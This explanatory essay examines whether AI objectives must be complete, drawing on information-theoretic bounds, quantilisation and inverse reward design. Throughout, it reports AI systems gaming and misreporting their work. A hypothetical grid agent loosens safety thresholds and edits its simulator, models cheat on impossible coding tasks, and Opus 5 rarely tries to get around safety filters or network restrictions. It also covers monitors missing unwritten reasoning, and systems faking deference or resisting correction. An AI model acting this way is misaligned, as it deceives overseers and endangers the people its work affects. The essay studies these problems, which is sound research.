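Wang and Huang's proof assumes that evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, which is the point in dispute. They intended their axioms to be ones that no alignment researcher would deny, but someone who believes that designers can measure everything that matters in a small task rejects this one, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their framework wouldn't apply if evaluation covered every quality. They think this is possible in formal verification, where a program is proved to meet a mathematical specification, but unrealistic for general AI. An analyst can always list one more quality that the evaluation misses, but how much is lost by missing it depends on how much the designer cares about it.

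A developer might try to avoid the problem by giving one overall score to everything a system does. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives feedback on only one dimension and leaves the others uncontrolled. But the designer's goal in their own model is also a single number, the weighted total of all the qualities, and a score equal to that total would lead the system to divide its effort in the best possible way. A single score is therefore enough if it changes by the right amount whenever a quality does. Whether anyone could build such a score depends partly on how much information it would require.

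The model also assumes that systems respond to evaluation. Wang and Huang say that denying this means denying that alignment training can work at all. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks no system ever responds, but a given system may respond to a given incentive strongly, weakly or not at all. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore treats responsiveness as something to measure in each agent.

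Even if we grant every assumption, putting too little effort into an unmeasured quality is different from exploiting a loophole. The evaluation in the model measures its K qualities accurately, and the coding assistant can't rewrite the tests, so it can raise its score only by writing more correct programs. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating. She raised the scores without teaching the basic skills that the tests measure. A teacher who replaces creative writing with drills neglects something the tests don't measure, but her students may still learn those basic skills.

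Wang and Huang only conjecture about this second kind of behaviour. They suggest that, above some level of capability, a system would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing more of it, but they acknowledge that their argument for this is partial. They prove that designers get less of whatever they don't measure, but this doesn't imply that a strong optimiser will find a way to score well while doing something unacceptable. The coding assistant's specification may even be complete if its designer is content to lose 5 percent and nothing worse scores well.

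### Values that don't stay fixed

So far, the designer has had a definite goal, but the objective has covered only part of it. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that human values do not give designers such a definite goal to specify. The argument combines three problems from philosophy.

One reason is that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do, as David Hume observed. Someone who picks one chatbot answer over another may be acting on a deep moral commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so designers can't use more records of the same kind to determine which choices the system ought to respect.

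Another reason comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A system that moderates online content has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Any fixed weighting of the four will sometimes sacrifice something important.

The last reason is what Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem. An AI system can change the world so much that the ideas its designers relied on no longer fit. For example, developers might train an assistant to ask for approval before important actions. Over time, users become attached to it and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains their consent by the original definition, but that consent no longer protects them as it used to.

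Spizzirri claims that solving any one of these problems requires solving the others first. Designers who want to weigh competing values need to justify the weights, and data about people's choices can't do that. Even justified weights would go out of date, and regular updates would run into the same problems.

This argument concerns alignment that lasts as systems become far more capable and autonomous and meet situations unlike their training. Spizzirri accepts that current methods have great practical value and describes the trap as a limit on what they can achieve. The argument is much weaker against a reward for a limited task. OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, and a specification only had to convey that fact about them, without proving that anyone ought to finish boat races. Conflicts between values are no more of an obstacle than the incomparable options discussed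 earlier, as long as designers would accept more than one resolution. Human moderators also have to sacrifice something in hard cases, and we don't conclude that every decision they make is unacceptable.

People who sign long contracts expect change and plan to renegotiate. Spizzirri concedes that "partial and iterative specification of processes and constraints" may work in practice, and hopes systems could develop values through interaction instead of receiving a full list. Stanczak and colleagues see some advantage in leaving objectives open, because the people a system affects can then help decide what it should do.

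But revising the objective is a weaker answer in the consent example. Someone has to notice that approval no longer means what it did, and the obvious people to ask are the users, whose judgement the assistant has already influenced. The CoastRunners boat could not change anyone's idea of what it means to finish a race, but an assistant that talks to millions of people every day might gradually change what they are willing to accept. Its designers could keep updating its objective from users' answers without detecting the change.

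## How much would a designer have to tell the system?

A single score could guide a system perfectly if it changed by the right amount whenever anything the designer cares about changed. We can use information theory to estimate how much information a designer would have to convey to build such a score, and whether much less would be enough.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would have to ask to settle an unknown quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

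H(X) = sum over x of p(x) × log₂(1 / p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely rooms has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has only 0.08 bits, because its outcome is almost certain before the flip.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows Y. Suppose a robot has to clean one of eight rooms, four on each of two floors. A message that names the floor reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so it carries 1 bit about the room.

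### Does every specification leave something out?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of a concept like harm must be incomplete. Young treats what really counts as harm as one random quantity and the AI's specification as another, and claims that

I(harm; specification) < H(harm)

whenever harm is external to the system and at all ambiguous or dependent on context. More data or a better learning algorithm would not close the gap.

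Young derives this partly from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. If harm shapes the training data and the data shape the specification, the specification can't contain more information about harm than the data do. But this rules out only a specification with more information than harm itself has. To show that the specification has strictly less, Young also relies on harm being external, so the argument depends on what "external" means.

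Suppose a hospital's ethics committee is about to rule on whether a risky treatment counts as harmful, and outsiders think both rulings are equally likely. The ruling has an entropy of 1 bit and the AI has no part in it, yet a one-word memo conveys it completely. If "external" means only that something outside the AI settles the question, the strict inequality can be false. If it means that no specification could settle the question, the inequality follows, but only because the premise already assumes it. Young cites the philosophers Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and W. V. O. Quine to support the intuition that concepts like harm don't reduce to rules, and that view supports the claim more than the mathematics does.

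*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. This definition is short, but it doesn't specify the default or the value of each outcome, which make up most of the information a designer would have to supply. When a surgeon amputates a leg to save a life, for example, whether the amputation counts as harm depends on whether the default is a healthy patient or a dying one.

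Missing information also doesn't always matter. Suppose a delivery robot can take any of 1,024 numbered routes through a hospital, and each is acceptable or unacceptable with equal probability, independently of the others. Specifying which routes are acceptable takes 1,024 bits. Identifying the first acceptable route takes only about 2 bits on average, and a robot that always follows it never takes an unacceptable route.

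Young proposes measuring how well aligned a system is by the ratio I(harm; specification) / H(harm). The 2-bit instruction scores 0.2 percent. A list with one verdict missing scores 99.9 percent. But if the missing verdict is for the shortest route and the robot prefers short routes, there is an even chance that it will do something unacceptable every day.

Young also suggests estimating the entropy of harm from how often people disagree about cases such as medical triage. But if doctors split evenly over which of two patients to treat first, a designer may accept either choice. The disagreement then adds one bit of entropy that the designer does not need to convey.

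### A bound for very capable systems

A more useful question is how much information a system needs to keep its results acceptable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower limit on that amount for systems that are very good at achieving the objectives they are given.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both the agent's reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

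Their model has four steps:

1. The designer has a true reward r*, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole history. For the coding agent, it includes all future requests, data and logs.
2. The designer conveys some information about r*, from which the system gets a proxy reward r̂. The proxy also scores outcomes only, and it is fixed before the system learns about its environment.
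3. The system learns the environment, meaning the probability of each outcome under each policy.
4. The system follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to disaster, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also stresses. Marklund and colleagues therefore define catastrophe separately, by comparing two baselines.

The first, which they call contemporary value, is the best average true reward from a policy that someone chooses with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The second, primordial value, is the best average true reward when a very capable system maximises a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot might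 try to maximise the score that a random network gives its camera images. It would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety threshold between the two and call average performance below it catastrophic. This is a broad use of the word, because with a threshold just under the contemporary value, even a slight decline in the grid's service would count as catastrophic.

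Their main theorem gives the information that the proxy must contain if average performance is to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / A) × D(T, B).

Here T is the safety threshold. B is the baseline term, equal to primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. A is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and D is a divergence:

D(T, B) = T × log₂(T / B) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T) / (1 − B)).

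This is the KL divergence from earlier, applied to two biased coins that land heads with probabilities T and B. When B is small, D is roughly T times the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a thousand possibilities.

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face. When attainability is low, the designer must give the system more information, because it needs alternatives to the outcomes it can't reach. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a system working down a list of them would on average try about a million before finding one it could reach.

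Marklund and colleagues show why the two factors multiply in a toy case. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe and is randomly assigned to one of L groups. Only the outcomes in one group will be attainable, but the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group. The system will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. So to reach the threshold, the designer has to make sure that a safe outcome has the highest proxy reward in enough of the groups. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the amounts needed for each group add up. Concentrating on a few groups doesn't reduce the total either, because each further gain in reliability within a group takes more information than the last.

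### From four bits to half a megabyte

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term is 0.001. The divergence is then

0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 bits.

With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) of information about the true reward. The table shows the same calculation for other values, with the threshold still at 0.5.

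| Baseline term | Divergence | Attainability 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 bits | 92 bytes | 92 kilobytes | 92 gigabytes |
| 0.001 | 4 bits | 0.5 kilobytes | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
| One in a million | 9 bits | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| One in 10³⁰ | 49 bits | 6.1 kilobytes | 6.1 megabytes | 6.1 terabytes |

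The amount of information depends far more on attainability than on the baseline. Making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies it by a thousand, while making the baseline a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits to the divergence.

A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 4 million choices to convey half a megabyte. That is 40 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train their proxy reward models. Collecting them would be expensive, but a large company might be able to afford it. Half a terabyte would take at least 4 trillion choices, which is more than even a large company could collect.

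Marklund and colleagues call the information "prohibitively large", so they must mean far more than half a megabyte. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome is a full record of everything that happens. Any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might need to list millions or billions of them.

The second part of this reasoning is more convincing than the first. The designer only has to point to a safe history, even though describing one in full may take terabytes. If half of all histories were safe, a couple of bits would be enough, however long each history was. For the divergence to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, a safe outcome would have to be about as unlikely as 16 trillion coin flips all landing heads.

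Such odds aren't absurd if outcomes include every possible stream of images and log entries, since almost all of those are meaningless noise. Similarly, the fraction of letter strings that are English shrinks exponentially with length. But a designer shouldn't need terabytes to explain that people don't want the world turned into noise. A system with prior information about what the world normally looks like could learn that from a sentence, unless the model assumes that the system can't generalise.

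### What the bound takes for granted

The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday would be bad gives the system no reason to avoid one on Tuesday.

A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, and the system knows the boundaries, so it can generalise perfectly within each category but not at all between them. The formula stays the same except that A becomes the attainability of the most attainable category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. If each policy's result is certain, and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a category is exactly as attainable as any single outcome in it.

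They describe that assumption as extreme, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, but independently of the others in its category. If each category has a thousand outcomes, the chance that at least one in a given category is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. With a million outcomes in each category, it falls to about 6 bits.

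Many things people care about seem to behave like broad categories. A competent engineer can nearly always find some way to keep the power on at a hospital, even though nobody can bring about one exact history, down to the last log entry. But the true reward must be the same for every history in a category, and some histories in which the hospital keeps its power are terrible in other ways. Categories narrow enough to exclude all of those histories might be much harder to attain.

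The theorems also apply only to rewards that depend on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call these consequentialist and contrast them with deontological objectives, which judge actions directly and can take far less information to specify. They note that a coding agent that does nothing leaves the electricity company as it is, and "do nothing" is a very short instruction. An outcome-based reward might need millions of bits to do as well. People have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so leaving it alone is usually tolerable, whereas most possible outcomes are not.

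But a designer who judges only actions must already know which actions are good, as in the Go example. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer could use an outcome-based reward to ask a system to cure cancer even though nobody knows how. A designer who switches to judging actions therefore gives up much of what makes a very capable system attractive.

The length of the message also depends on when the designer sends it. In the toy case, a designer who could wait to see which group of outcomes was attainable would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest that systems could keep learning what people want after they start work, from feedback, from questions about uncertain cases and from the environment itself. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe. They also say that their results cover any objective from current industrial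 methods, but acknowledge that a deployed model which has stopped learning isn't explicitly maximising an outcome-based objective. They leave for later the question of whether such a model might act as though it were.

### What a trained model already knows

The bound applies to all the information the proxy contains about the true reward, whoever supplied it. Since language models have learned many human concepts from text, a safe reward might contain gigabytes of information about human preferences that the designer didn't have to write.

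*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) provides some early evidence for this. The paper aims for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and acknowledges that these criteria, chosen for being simple and memorable, are also ambiguous. A simple prompt significantly improved how well language models picked the better response on tests of these qualities. A prompt contains very little information compared with everything that separates good answers from bad ones, so the models must have already learned much of the difference. But choosing between ordinary responses is easier than judging the strange outcomes that a very capable optimiser might find.

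As with o3's plans to cheat, a system may know what people want and still not do it. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, describes a language model that understands what people want better than the reward model that scores it, but still writes whatever the reward model favours. In such a case, the designer needs a way to make the system act on what it already knows about human preferences, rather than to tell it more about them.

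### A poor proxy can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit will improve on the contemporary value, as long as the system doesn't optimise it too hard.

The limit on optimisation is the KL penalty described earlier. Here the starting point, P₀, is a random choice among the policies that look best without any information, and the system moves to the distribution P that maximises

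λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero pressure nothing changes, and average performance equals the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues prove that for a suitable proxy, the first slight increase in pressure raises the average true reward. The only further condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in their true value.

Suppose two policies look equally good in advance, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. A hint about which is better that is right 51 percent of the time contains only about 0.0003 bits of information, but following it raises the average result from 0.5 to 0.502.

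The proxy in the proof is the true reward, scaled down and mixed with random noise, so its signal is very weak but unbiased. The coding agent's reward was biased because it consistently favoured looser safety thresholds, and the theorem doesn't show that mild optimisation of such a reward would help. It also doesn't give the size of the improvement or the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm.

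### Writing the right rule and checking that a program obeys it

Two other results from 2026 set limits that are easy to confuse with these. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code which of them may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper knows this rule and has unlimited time. Even so, if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval, no finite rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

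A program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it found one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove it for centuries. More generally, anyone with a rulebook that approved every safe program and no others could use it to identify every program that runs for ever, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible.

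The rule in this example is short and exact, and it covers every case. Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle "computational, not informational", whereas the designer in Marklund and colleagues' model lacks room to say what they want.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a similar result for filters that screen a language model's output. For a model that could produce any string of text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything else if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden. They take the policy on what is forbidden as given, and warn that even perfect enforcement wouldn't show that it was the right policy.

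A specification can be incomplete whether or not compliance with it can be checked. A filter can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases even if the list misses most of what its author was worried about. The rule against the forbidden action misses nothing, but nobody can certify every program that obeys it. So a designer whose reward left something out can't blame the halting problem. Young also argues that a specification might be incomplete even if an AI could easily check its own compliance.

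Neither of the newer results implies that failures are common. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that programs built to defeat the gatekeeper cause the trouble, not typical ones. Amer and colleagues likewise put no minimum on a filter's average error rate. They add that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on any list of actions if it sees each action as a program runs and can stop it. The electricity company could use such a monitor to stop its coding agent from editing the simulator or loosening the safety thresholds, but only if someone had thought to put those actions on the list.

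## When is an incomplete objective good enough?

An electricity company can accept an incomplete reward for its coding agent if something else keeps the agent from doing harm. The results that make incomplete rewards look dangerous mostly assume that nobody revises the objective, that the system optimises it very hard, and that the domain allows more behaviours than anyone could list. Designers can often change at least one of these conditions, which is the best reason not to demand completeness, although each change has drawbacks.

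### Listing what the system may do

The company could list the actions it approves instead of those it bans. The agent could then restart a server or undo the latest update, for example, but any action not on the list would be blocked. If the designer forgets an action, the agent can't take it, so an oversight usually makes the agent less useful rather than creating a loophole. A short list also leaves few possible policies. If the agent can't randomise among them, some useful proxy is almost always safe, as Skalse and colleagues argued, though the designer still has to find it.

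A designer who gives the agent a list of approved actions can still approve too much. An entry such as "edit a configuration file" would let the agent loosen the sensor thresholds. Approved actions can also do harm in combination. Restarting one server is routine, but restarting all of them at once might cause a blackout. Narrower entries would help, but they would make the list longer and rule out more of the unexpected solutions that make a capable agent worth using.

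*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more flexible arrangement with three parts. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The specification can leave out most of what the designers want, because it only has to exclude what they would not accept. But the proof relies on the world model. If the model omits the damage that a loose threshold can do to a transformer, the verifier may approve an agent that loosens the threshold. The proposal therefore requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which moves much of the demand for completeness from the reward to the model.

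Test results from a narrow domain depend on the domain staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without any. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the test result might then no longer hold.

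### Optimising less

Designers can also limit how far a system searches for high scores by stopping training early or by penalising the system for moving away from a trusted policy. Marklund and colleagues proved that some proxy always helps if the system optimises it gently enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the penalty can work well for language models when the trusted policy already performs well, but for many other tasks nobody has such a policy.

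The usual KL penalty also puts no fixed limit on how much more common a rare disaster can become. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, a policy with a small KL divergence gave one-in-a-billion answers 1 percent of the time. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, which does set such a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

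A quantiliser starts from a range of trusted behaviour, such as recordings of people doing the task. It ranks that behaviour by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction, q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a 0.1-quantiliser, which picks from the top 10 percent. With q = 1 the system imitates people, and as q approaches zero it picks only the highest-scoring behaviour that any of them showed.

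If people choose an action a with probability D(a), the quantiliser chooses it with probability of at most D(a)/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the people it copies.

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought to put in the reward.

Suppose the most profitable one in 10,000 of the plans that human traders follow would crash the market. Suppose also that profits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1,000.

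| q | Average profit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | £0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | £1,755 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | £2,665 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | £3,959 | Certain |

The 0.1-quantiliser earns 44 percent of the profit shown in the last row, with a thousandth of the risk. But a risk of one in a thousand may be too high for a program that trades every day, and designers need some idea of how often people's own plans are disastrous to choose q well.

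If a program quantilises each of 20 successive trades separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of trades can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it was before. That removes most of the protection if the harm comes from the whole sequence. Ranking complete 20-trade plans would keep the factor at 2, but the program would then need examples of complete plans.

The bound on costs is also not quite a bound on results, because the proxy may have left out benefits too. Suppose half the recordings contain a hidden harm and the other half a hidden benefit of the same size, so that they cancel out on average. A quantiliser might happen to choose only from the harmful half. Carey's version of the guarantee allows for this:

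average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

Here k is the upper limit on the average hidden harm of the demonstrations, and c is the largest hidden benefit any behaviour could have. At q = 0.1, each one-point increase in c weakens the guarantee by nine points. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilisation gives no guarantee.

In practice, the proxy more often gives too much reward than too little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that most of the examples of reward hacking that Krakovna and colleagues collected come from excessive rewards. When a proxy never undervalues anything, c is zero and the guarantee is strongest.

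Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks with flawed rewards, and in all three they scored higher on the true reward than optimisers trained on the flawed one. The quantilisers copied recordings of human play, between 380 and 3,835 for each task. In one task, a car had to get out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right, so the optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so the optimiser made it lean until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

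The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. They clearly beat it only in the hopping-robot task, and only with q = 0.01, which leaves about 38 of the 3,835 recordings to learn from. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on all three tasks, which is more than these results show. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. So the experiments support staying close to human behaviour more strongly than they support choosing the highest-scoring part of it.

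### Copying people or approving actions

Carey proves that if a designer can't put any limit on what the proxy leaves out, pure imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee. An imitator has no proxy to exploit, and if it copies accurately, it does as well as the people it copied. It also repeats their mistakes and can't outperform them. In a situation none of them faced, it has to extrapolate, and the guarantee no longer applies.

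A designer who wants more than imitation can reward actions that a person approves of in advance. The electricity company's engineers could score each change the coding agent proposes by whether it looks sound, and ignore the number of outages that follow. Loosening the thresholds would then earn no reward unless an engineer thought it was a good idea. The agent could still propose changes that the engineers would never have thought of, as long as they could recognise a good one.

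This removes the agent's incentive to produce a good outage record by bad means, but gives it an incentive to write proposals that look good. The engineers' approval is also a proxy, and it is least reliable for long or unfamiliar changes, where the agent could help most.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a system treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, whereas most training treats it as definitive. The system considers which true rewards might have led a sensible designer to write the stated one for the situations they had in mind, then looks for behaviour that would be acceptable under all the likely candidates.

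Suppose the designer of the box-moving robot tested it in a room without vases. The designer could have left vases out of the reward for that room whether or not they cared about vases, so the omission isn't evidence either way. If the robot starts with even odds that breaking a vase would lose the designer 20 points, the expected loss from driving through one is 10 points. The robot will therefore take a detour that loses only 1 point.

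The result is different if the test room did contain a vase. A designer who cared about vases would probably have seen it break and changed the reward. If such a designer would miss the problem only 2 percent of the time, the chance that vases matter falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent. The expected loss from breaking one is then 0.4 points, so the robot drives straight through.

This method works only if the robot already treats broken vases as something a designer might care about. If its list of such possibilities is very long, it might avoid touching anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the method assumes the stated reward gave nearly ideal behaviour in the situations it was written for. That assumption fails for CoastRunners, where the boat misbehaved on the track the score was meant for. They also doubt that designers can easily supply the starting odds.

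An assistance game extends the idea to a system and a person who act together. Both have the same true reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to learn it from what the person says and does. Suppose the robot now loses 8 points by taking the detour and 1 point by asking about the vase. Driving through still has an expected loss of 10. Asking has an expected loss of 5, which is the 1 point for asking plus an even chance of losing 8 more on the detour, so the robot asks.

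A robot that is uncertain in this way has a reason to accept correction, because an order to stop is further evidence about the true reward. The reason disappears once the robot becomes confident. If it put the chance that vases matter at 1 percent, it would expect to lose only 0.2 points by driving through, so asking wouldn't be worthwhile by its own estimate, even if vases did matter.

### Correcting the system as it works

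People can also keep revising the objective or step in after a system starts work. The experiments on repairing rewards suggest that this can succeed with few judgements, as long as someone recognises the bad behaviour before it does serious damage. If the system is very capable, it must also not interfere with the correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that earlier researchers weren't optimistic about designing powerful systems that would neither resist changes to their rewards nor manipulate the people making those changes.

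They suggest one way to detect such a system. A badly aligned system loses more from human intervention, which replaces the action it prefers with one it values much less. Willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a sign of good alignment. But they note that a system could fake this sign by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with people and acting alone on the rest. A useful test would have to consider which decisions the system refers to people as well as how many.

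### Filling gaps from shared norms

People cope with incomplete instructions all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the box-moving robot with a human mover whose contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases. She walks around the vase anyway. Courts and customs add implied terms to her contract, and she can work out what they are. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

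A fixed rule against breaking vases wouldn't work in every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment trauma patients urgently need, so nobody would care about the vase. They also imagine that the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Writing down the right answer for every such case would be as hard as writing a complete contract. They argued in 2018 that a system should instead learn to consult a community's norms as the mover does, and that AI would need new technical tools for this.

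Language models now have some of that ability, because the text they learn from is full of such norms. Stanczak and colleagues call the human version normative competence, the ability to judge what is appropriate in a given context. In their example, a model suggests a bar for the evening to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. The user hadn't mentioned alcohol, but a person with ordinary local knowledge would have known not to suggest a bar.

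Developers also write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how a model should behave. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the later stages of training aimed to make the model behave in line with the values in such a constitution, and the model scored particularly high on adherence to it. Such a document can be fairly short because the model has already learned what words such as "honest" usually mean. It leaves many cases open, but a model can interpret its purpose, whereas the agent trained on the CoastRunners score had no purpose to interpret.

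Stating a rule's purpose sometimes makes a clear difference. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which a policy ruled out direct modifications, and the model helped the customer by an indirect route. When Anthropic added that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loophole. Anthropic also saw the original behaviour as creative problem solving that customers valued, so even the developer was unsure whether the loophole needed closing.

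Norms can also fill gaps in an objective badly. According to a headline in Newsroom America's *Tag* listing for reward hacking, a study found that 94 percent of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only legitimate work. The headline is weak evidence because it comes from an automated newsroom, but the result is plausible, since an agent that learns norms from its colleagues will also learn bad ones.

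### Why understanding isn't enough

The human mover avoids the vase because she knows the norm and would face consequences for breaking it. A language model may know the norm just as well and still not act on it, as with o3. If a model passes its tests by editing them and the score doesn't reflect this, training makes the model more likely to edit tests, even if it could have explained what the programmer wanted. That knowledge can even help a model disguise cheating as honest work.

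Designers who rely on a model to fill gaps in its objective therefore need to train it to act on the intention it infers, and test whether it does. Some recent tests measure this fairly directly.

### How often recent models game their objectives

Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. It runs the tasks with and without a prompt that discourages hacking. The online summary *Reward Hacking* gives the coding results for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, as well as results for similar impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer's graphical interface. All Things How gives the coding results for Opus 4.7.

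| Impossible tasks | Model | Cheating without the prompt | Cheating with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Coding | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The prompt cut cheating by nearly three-quarters for Opus 4.7 on coding and for Mythos Preview on computer use. It helped Opus 4.6 little on coding and not at all on computer use. This suggests that the newer models respond better when told what the user wants, which mostly didn't work for o3 in METR's test. The coding percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts each, and small differences between them may mean little.

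These rates also don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company gives some idea of everyday behaviour. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain improper access to a service, to finish the user's task. But this kind of monitoring counts broken restrictions, and a model can game a test without breaking any.

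Independent results from December 2026 differ widely between developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios and measured how often they exploited the scoring system instead of completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, though it has also developed other tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

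None of these developers had a complete objective, so incompleteness alone can't explain why one model cheated almost 80 times as often as another. How developers handle the gaps seems to matter a great deal, although the reports don't identify which measures made the difference. The 25 scenarios can also cover only a few of the ways a model might cheat.

Low rates may also make the models look better than they are. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often models notice that they are being tested, and that monitors which read a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's evaluators are also largely models from the same family, so they may share the tested model's assumptions. The post argues that some of the system card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify,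 but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

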